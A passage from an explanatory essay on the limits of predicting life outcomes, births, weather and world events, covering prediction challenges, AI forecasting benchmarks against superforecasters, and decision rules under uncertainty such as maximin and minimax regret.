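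The best R² scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. For a score of 0.05, it was about 2.5% smaller.

Salganik and colleagues also ran a benchmark model with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

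The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were more similar to each other than the best predictions were to the truth. They also tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or very low grades. Any one team's incompetence is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the remaining error may still have been reducible, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families and may have lacked the cases they needed to find real patterns.

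### Interviews with the families

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They focused on children whose grades at 15 were far above or below what the best algorithm had predicted. That algorithm had an R² of 0.19 for grades. They also included some children whose grades it had predicted well. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

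Some of the children's lives changed after age nine, when the records used for prediction ended. Bella had a stable and happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles went to an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could supervise him. In the term when the survey measured his grades, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother soon stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

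In other cases, the relevant facts existed before age nine but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address in a better school district. Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. For Hennessey, the survey did include the right question, and she answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Many children who chose the same answer probably had much milder problems. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

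These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact. Other children lost a parent and kept up their grades, and the interviews cannot show how much better the predictions would have been if the survey had covered neighbours or family violence in more detail. A sample of 40 deliberately selected families also cannot show how much of the total error each cause accounts for. Perhaps the most useful finding is that Lundberg and colleagues identified no small set of missing variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions; few other children, for example, had a neighbour like the one who mattered to Lola.

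They also explain why learning error was probably high. Even if an expert could reduce the 12,942 variables to the 1,000 most important ones and knew that no more than two interact at a time, that would leave 1,000 separate effects and 499,500 possible pairwise interactions to estimate from about 2,000 families.

### Hundreds of outcomes from the same families

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including income, health and how often the child ate breakfast. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, selected the one that performed best on one part of the data and tested it on another.

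The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes it was zero or less, so the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each result with a regression on a single variable, which the computer picked for its correlation with the outcome. The full procedure's median gain in R² over this regression was 0.01.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict:

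| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the full procedure | R² with one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Main caregiver ever a regular smoker | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Child diagnosed with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most of these outcomes change slowly or cannot be undone, so an earlier measurement of the same thing already predicts them well. Height is less of a success for machine learning than it looks, because the single variable the computer picked was the child's sex. When the researchers added height at age nine relative to other children, this two-variable model also scored 0.62.

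Combined measures were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. Material hardship, for example, averages 11 questions about hunger, unpaid bills and similar problems, so a chance event that affects one answer matters less. Similarly, an average of Charles's grades over several years would have largely hidden his term in the basement.

The results are preliminary because Cantrell and colleagues used only half of the families and are keeping the other half for a final check. They also used standard methods rather than tailoring a model to each outcome, though their scores were close to those of the Challenge winners on the five outcomes both studies covered. The six-year gap between the last record and the outcome also makes prediction harder than in many real applications, which predict only weeks or months ahead. On the other hand, they trained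 and tested their models on children of the same generation, which avoids the problem of a changing population.

Length of life may be even harder to predict. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best combination of algorithms had a holdout R² of 0.013. Most of its predicted ages at death fell between 76 and 82, so it could barely distinguish people who died early from those who lived very long lives.

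### Predicting births in the Netherlands

Studies with about 2,000 training cases do not show whether having far more cases would improve predictions. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report a test with millions of cases. They asked researchers to use information up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, biological or adopted, between 2021 and 2023.

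The 147 participants could use a long-running survey that covered health, values, relationships and plans for children. It had known outcomes for 1,382 people, 987 in the training data and 395 in the holdout data. A smaller group also worked with government registers of the whole population, which cover income, education, jobs, housing, benefits and family ties, in many cases back to the mid-1990s. The training data for this part included about 4 million people.

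The organisers scored the entries with three related measures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when the two are far apart, so a model cannot get a high score by predicting a birth for everyone or for only a few obvious cases. But F1 does not reflect how serious each kind of error is, so the model with the highest F1 is not necessarily the best one for a particular decision.

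| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| F1 from basic demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 from stated intentions alone | not available | 0.64 |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The register result means that, in a group of 1,000 people of whom 150 go on to have a child, the best model would predict a birth for about 175. About 96 of those predictions would be correct, and the model would miss the other 54 parents.

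The demographic baseline used age, sex, education, partnership, number of children and the age of the youngest. The best models scored about three times as high, so the extra information helped. In the survey, though, much of the advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model with only the answer to this question scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models did better. When the organisers removed the intentions variables from two strong models and retrained them, the scores dropped substantially.

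The gap between 0.76 and 0.59 exaggerates the survey's advantage. Births were more common among survey members with known outcomes, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the registers, where 15% of people had a child, the best survey model scored 0.63. The survey's holdout sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.76 ran from 0.68 to 0.83. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the lower squared error, even though it was trained on about a thousand people instead of 4 million.

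More training cases would probably not have changed this much, since the best register model improved little after about 100,000. More advanced methods did not help either. A language model trained further on life histories written out as text and a similar neural network trained on coded sequences of life events both scored 0.57, just below the 0.59 of a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. These results suggest that most of the remaining error came from information missing from the registers, though a future method might still find something in them that these models did not.

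Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the cases that had both kinds of data.

### A ceiling from the biology of conception

Researchers know a fair amount about how chance affects births, which is unusual among life outcomes. A couple who want a child may conceive in the first month or after three years, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. Sivak and colleagues used this knowledge to estimate how accurately a model could predict births if such chance events were its only source of error.

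The researchers created an artificial population by drawing repeatedly from 1,231 women in the survey, keeping each woman's age, partnership status and intentions. Every simulated woman who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive from the start. Each received a random level of fertility, which declined with age, and then conceived or not by chance each month. Pregnancies ended in a live birth with a probability that depended on age. The other women had no children, except for a few whose contraception failed at random. The researchers then trained a model on part of this population, using only age, partnership and intentions, and tested it on the rest. Since nothing else affected the outcomes, the model's errors came from the chance built into the simulation.

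If contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, the highest possible F1 score was 0.94 in the survey and 0.96 in the registers. If it caused all unplanned births, an estimated 17% of Dutch births, the maximum fell to 0.86 and 0.88. The actual models scored 0.76 and 0.59, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains some but far from all of their errors. To reach the survey maximum, the best survey model would have had to raise its recall from 66% to between 83% and 99% without losing precision. Over all rounds of the survey competition, recall among the high-precision entries rose by only eight percentage points.

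Better methods may not be able to close the whole gap. The simulated women never changed their minds, never separated, and always had a partner who wanted the same thing. Real couples break up, lose jobs and fall ill, and these events are also partly due to chance, so Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower. But they also acknowledge that genes and environmental exposures may explain some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treated as random, which would raise the ceiling.

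The simulated ceiling applies to someone who knows what each woman intends, but the registers do not record intentions. Two women with identical register entries may have opposite plans, and this difference is part of the irreducible error for anyone who has only the registers. The best possible score from the registers alone must therefore be below the simulated ceiling, by an amount that nobody has measured.

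### Irreducible relative to what?

Yan and Rahal (2025) raise a similar general objection in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They argue that an error can be called irreducible only relative to a particular set of information, since new measurements can allow a model to learn what it could not learn before.

Suppose one of the two pupils with identical records had a neighbour who got her ready for school. If the next survey includes a question about neighbours, the pupils' records will no longer be identical. A model trained on enough similar cases could then predict 3.5 for one and 2.5 for the other, and the irreducible error of 0.25 would disappear.

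Yan and Rahal distinguish epistemic error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from genuine randomness. Sources of epistemic error include missing or badly measured inputs, a badly measured outcome, and a model of the wrong form. Only aleatoric error is irreducible in an absolute sense. To measure it, researchers would have to eliminate every other source of error, and they could not know when they had done so. Yan and Rahal conclude that we should speak only tentatively about how predictable something is, and only with reference to current data and technology.

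Lundberg and colleagues can accept most of this. They define irreducible error as a property of the task and say that changing the task can reduce it. Their equation still holds for any fixed set of variables, so no method, however advanced, can distinguish between people whose records are the same. And 160 teams with nearly 13,000 variables could not predict American teenagers' grades at all accurately. An agency with similar records, predicting over a similar period, has little reason to expect much better.

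Neither the Challenge nor the Dutch simulation can establish that grades, evictions or births are unpredictable in themselves, or that the limits on predicting them are permanent. Sivak and colleagues largely agree. They call much of the variation in their simulation "likely irreducible in practice", because reducing it would require data on individual cycles and events inside cells.

The objection applies equally to optimism, because if nobody can know where the limit is, nobody can know that it is far away. Yan and Rahal write that newer computational approaches are beginning to allow high accuracy, and that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict. The Dutch competition tried two of the newer approaches on some of the most detailed population data in the world, and neither beat the older method, although this result covers only one outcome.

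How well a prediction can inform a decision depends mainly on what someone can find out before having to act. Charles moved to the basement years after the last record that the algorithms could use, so better questions at age nine would not have revealed the move. A school that made a new prediction every term could have noticed the change. Yan and Rahal similarly point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than three elections from now. Weather is also harder to forecast further ahead, because small measurement errors grow with time.

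A school that had no way of knowing that Bella's father would die did not make a mistake by not offering her help in advance. But it can be a mistake to design a system that leaves out a highly informative question that is easy to ask. An agency forecasting demand for nursery places would learn more from asking people about their plans than from buying a more powerful computer, as long as people had no reason to hide those plans.

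### What moderate accuracy is worth

A prediction can be poor by scientific standards and still be useful to an organisation deciding whom to help. How much more the organisation should spend on accuracy depends on what else it could do with the money. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares better prediction with wider access, which means helping more people. His prediction-access ratio is the gain from a small increase in access divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction.

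In his simplest model, each person's benefit from the programme follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The programme has room for a share α of the population and takes the people with the highest predicted benefits. The predictions explain a share γ² of the variance in benefits. The average gain per member of the population is then

α × μ + γ × σ × φ(z)

where z is the cut-off that a share α of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The first term is what the programme would achieve by choosing people at random, and the second is what prediction adds.

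Suppose a city has 10,000 pupils and enough tutors for 200 of them. Tutoring raises test scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the city's model explains 4% of the variance in this benefit, so γ is 0.2. Choosing pupils at random would produce a total gain of 400 points. Choosing them with this very weak model would produce about 1,370 points, more than three times as much.

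The city can either hire more tutors or improve the model. With places for 300 pupils and the same model, the total rises to about 1,960 points. To reach that total with 200 places, the model would have to explain more than 10% of the variance. That could be hard, given how little the best teams in the Fragile Families Challenge improved on a model with four variables.

Perdomo shows that when places are scarce and the average benefit is small relative to its spread, the ratio is roughly γ/α. For the city, that would be 0.2/0.02 = 10, though its sizeable average benefit makes the ratio higher. At a ratio of 10, widening access is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as an equal increase in γ. The exact ratio can be several times smaller than this approximation, but the rule explains why programmes with the scarcest places often have the most to gain from adding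 more.

The model optimistically assumes that the planner knows the costs and can predict how much each person will benefit, which is harder than predicting who will do badly. For example, a pupil who is almost certain to fail may gain nothing from tutoring, while one near the pass mark may gain a great deal.

Some programmes aim instead to reach the people who are worst off, whatever the average gain. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studied this problem using records of about 274,000 German jobseekers. Its model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. In about 15% of cases, unemployment lasted more than a year, Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment.

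Out of 1,000 new jobseekers, then, about 150 will become long-term unemployed. If caseworkers use the model to choose 250 people for a closer look, they will find about 84 of the 150, compared with 37 or 38 if they choose at random. To find three-quarters of the 150, they have to see about 400 people. With perfect predictions, they could find them all by seeing 150. An office with enough caseworkers can still reach most of these jobseekers using imperfect predictions.

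Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". Replacing random selection with a crude model helps a great deal, and so does the final improvement to near-perfect prediction if there are exactly as many places as people in need. Between these extremes, adding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction. In their mathematical model, one more percentage point of capacity is worth at least as much as one more point of R² whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of the population is at risk, and there are no more places than people at risk. Better prediction can still be the preferable choice once costs are included, since another caseworker needs a salary every year.

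They also replaced their model with a decision tree four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. The share of high-risk jobseekers found fell by 1% to 8%. An employment office could reasonably accept that loss in exchange for a rule its caseworkers can explain, or make up for it by seeing a few more people.

Both analyses assume that the programme helps people, or at least does them no harm. A jobseeker loses an hour in an unnecessary meeting with a caseworker, but a defendant detained unnecessarily may lose a job or a home. If a court detained people using predictions with the 55% precision of the Dutch register model, 45 of every 100 detentions would be unnecessary, and detaining more people would add to that number. A court that cannot get better predictions can still choose a milder action for which 55% precision is good enough, such as sending a text message before the hearing.

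## Forecasting events, and deciding when probabilities are unreliable

Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern the atmosphere and measure it around the clock, yet forecasts of day-to-day weather lose almost all their value after about two weeks, mainly because small measurement errors grow. Nobody has comparable laws or measurements for predicting a teenager's grades.

### How small errors limit a forecast

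In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, but the differences doubled about every four simulated days, and sometime in the second month the two runs stopped resembling each other. The simulation had no randomness. Lorenz had come across sensitivity to initial conditions, the defining feature of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome.

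Let e be the error in the starting measurements, E the largest error at which the forecast is still useful, and d the number of days an error takes to double. After t days the error is e × 2^(t/d), and it reaches E when

t = d × log₂(E / e)

Suppose the starting temperatures are off by 0.5 degrees, errors double every two days, and a forecast stops being useful when it is off by 4 degrees. The error reaches 4 degrees after three doublings, so the forecast is useful for six days. Halving the starting error to 0.25 degrees extends that to eight days. A 14-day forecast would need a starting error of about 0.03 degrees, one-sixteenth of the original.

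*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) estimates from high-resolution simulations that daily weather can be usefully forecast about ten days ahead, and that making the starting errors ten times smaller would extend this by up to five days. A tenfold reduction is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving would add at most about a day and a half on average.

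The formula sets no limit on how far ahead forecasts could reach with good enough measurements, but Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere probably does have a limit, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Each improvement in measurement then adds less time than the last. If halving the measurement error added two days the first time, one day the next, half a day after that and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days.

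Weather agencies deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If a storm hits the coast in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast probability is 30%, before any correction for past errors. Someone deciding whether to evacuate the coast can compare that probability with a threshold, as the clinic did with its risk scores.

A small change in starting conditions can make a very large difference to such a decision. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their altered simulation, the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. They found similar alternatives for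 four other hurricanes. Because they searched for dangerous outcomes, their results do not show how likely such outcomes were.

### What machine-learned weather models have changed

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell. Machine-learning models are trained on decades of past weather data to predict how the atmosphere will change. In 2023, Lam and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which forecasts up to ten days ahead in less than a minute, was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later, Price and colleagues reported that its successor GenCast, which produces ensembles of forecasts, was more accurate than the European forecasting centre's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

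Those gains are at ranges where forecasts were already useful. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast for dates throughout 2020, compared each forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error. After repeated adjustments, the average error at ten days was 86% lower, and the forecasts remained better than a simple baseline for more than 30 days.

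Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used data on weather that had not yet happened. To find out whether the adjustments corrected real errors in the starting conditions or compensated for faults in GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Its error fell too, but the reduction peaked at 21%, at four days. So the adjustments probably did both.

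These models may also be unsuitable for finding the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave a machine-learned model starting conditions with very small errors. The errors didn't initially grow as fast as theory and physics-based models predict. Anyone who relied on that model would wrongly conclude that weather is predictable indefinitely. With starting errors as large as those in real forecasts, the model behaved much more like the physics-based ones, so it could still be useful in practice. Vonich and Hakim's result is a good reason to look for better starting conditions, but it doesn't show that a 30-day forecast is possible.

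Rare storms raise a separate problem, which is whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (PNAS, 2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of the FourCastNet model on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others lacked them only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

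All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an agency that checked only average accuracy would not have known that the version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast a Category 5 storm. The versions trained without strong cyclones in just one ocean had some success forecasting them there, presumably because their training data included such storms elsewhere. The model could therefore generalize from one ocean to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

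Other tests on unusual weather have had mixed results. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that a physics-based model still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several machine-learned ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather was better overall at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024, but worse at predicting rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

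*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports more favourable results from testing three newer models, including GenCast, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use had a larger advantage over the European physics-based ensemble near cyclones than across the globe. These findings are consistent with the PNAS result, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. A sensible agency would use the learned models for most forecasts and keep a physics-based one running for storms unlike any on record.

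### Scoring forecasts of world events

Forecasters of wars, elections and prices have no equations to solve, so the best evidence of their skill is their record. The usual measure is again the Brier score, the average of (p − y)² for forecast p and outcome y. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone answers four questions:

| Question | Forecast | Did it happen? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
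| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.81 |

The average is about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 0.5 every time. If the fourth event had not happened, the average would have been about 0.04. Four questions are simply too few to separate skill from luck. (The original version of the score also counts the penalty on the event not happening, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question.)

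For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics. On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in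 the second.

The project gave some volunteers short training in probability, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to people with good records. It also made the combined forecasts more extreme. One formula for this is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. This makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because each of them would be more confident if they knew what the others knew. If they have all read the same newspaper article, however, the formula makes them overconfident.

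The project called the top 2% of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, when they should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

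### AI forecasters in 2026

Superforecasters have since become the standard for judging AI forecasters. Most of these AI systems are language models with added software that searches for news, breaks a question into smaller ones and combines several answers. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test, ForecastBench, with questions only about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. In 2024, superforecasters clearly outperformed the best language model on this test.

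By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the Cassi system ranked above the median superforecast on market questions.

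The comparison has a serious weakness because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this sets systems that keep improving against superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in defending them, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

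Dominus (2026) objects to the market questions for a different reason. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, which is already a good forecast. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters, including human groups. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system that repeated the price would therefore score very well, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of independent forecasting skill.

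Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids comparing new systems with an old human baseline. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

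| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Neither team clearly won in spring, but either could have been somewhat better, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

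Metaculus also runs a seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, Hindustan Times reports, and other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants had forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

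The human entrants were not necessarily the best available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. It attributes the bots' success largely to how much research they can do. One bot read Amharic election results from Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

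The best AI forecasters are probably about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. As with formulas and clinicians, equal accuracy is enough to matter to anyone paying for forecasts, because the automated version can be cheaper and faster. A superforecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, an AI company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

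### The forecasts that decisions need

Tournament questions are usually about whether something will happen. Someone making a decision also needs to know what will happen under each option. A minister considering compulsory vaccination, for example, needs forecasts of deaths with and without the policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions.

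An accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a forecaster correctly says a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. The opposition may be likely to win because the economy is already failing, in which case electing it would not cause the recession. To isolate the election's effect, the forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in who wins, but nobody can rerun an election to check the answer. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the result.

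Long-range forecasts are hard to check because their outcomes aren't known for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took about five minutes to estimate a 7% chance of halving American respiratory infections by 2040. Its reasons were sensible, but even once the outcome is known, one forecast will be little evidence of the system's accuracy.

Forecasts about AI have a poor record. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems that year, and Astral Codex Ten counts this among many forecasts that were too low. A single miss like this could be chance, but many in the same direction suggest a bias. They are not independent evidence, though, if one misjudgment about the pace of progress caused them all. The usual method of starting from the historical rate of change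 may work badly in a field where progress is speeding up.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the probabilities. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the breakages as a regular cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations without reliable probabilities, usually because there is no group of similar cases to calculate them from. He thought many business decisions were of this kind.

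Forecasting tournaments are evidence against an extreme version of this view. A disputed election or a company's stock market listing is unique in some ways, but good forecasters can compare it with loosely similar events and give probabilities that are useful over many questions. The tournaments do not show that anyone can give useful probabilities about the world in 30 years.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain rules of consistency, the person acts as though they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. On this view, a decision-maker always has probabilities, even if they are only personal opinions.

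In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break these rules. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

Many people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that

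P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves black more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer bets whose chances they know: red wins 30 times in 90, and black or yellow 60 times in 90. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself made such choices when he tested him, and wanted to keep them on reflection.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player who may pick the colour can cancel out the unknown proportion of black and yellow balls by tossing a coin. She bets on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is half the share of black balls plus half the share of yellow ones, which is half of 60/90, or one-third, whatever the proportions. The chance of drawing red is the same, so she gains nothing by avoiding the unknown colours. The argument is convincing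 for the urn when she can choose the colour. It is less helpful to a government facing a new disease, because the government has no coin toss that would cancel out the unknown quantities.

Savage also limited his theory to "small worlds", where a complete list of the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences is short enough to work with. He thought it would be ridiculous to draw up such a list even for planning a picnic. A tournament question creates a small world by fixing the possible answers and the date in advance. Most decisions do not come in this form, and an algorithm that calculates perfectly within a small world can still fail because of an event that nobody put on the list.

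### Three rules for one choice

Suppose a farmer must choose between three crops whose profits depend on the weather. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars and the results of applying three decision rules to them.

| Crop | Good rain | Moderate rain | Drought | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 30 | 63 | 30 | 30 |
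| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the probabilities of the three kinds of weather are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected value of A is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. The same calculation gives 63 for B and 50 for C, so A is the best option under the expected value rule.

Maximin uses no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst payoff is highest, which is C.

Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best one available in the same weather. The best payoffs are 100 in good rain, 60 in moderate rain and 50 in a drought. Crop A's regrets are therefore 0, 20 and 50; B's are 30, 0 and 20; and C's are 50, 10 and 0. The rule picks the crop whose largest regret is smallest, which is B.

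The probabilities used to calculate expected values may be wrong, and how much this matters depends on how large an error would change the best choice. If the chance of moderate rain stays at 0.3 and the chance of drought is q, the expected values are 82 − 100q for A, 67 − 40q for B and 50 for C. A is best when q is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 0.425, and C when it is above 0.425. A farmer who knows only that the chance of drought is between 5% and 20% can therefore choose A without a more precise estimate. But if a payoff of zero would mean losing the farm, she should replace the monetary payoffs with utilities before comparing expected values.

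Maximin leaves out too much because it compares options only by their worst outcomes. Someone following it would choose C even if A paid a million in good and moderate rain and 49 in a drought. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York, where he lives, and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane could crash, so under maximin he should stay in New York. The rule is more reasonable when the worst outcome is intolerable and has a real chance of occurring, and when avoiding it means giving up little.

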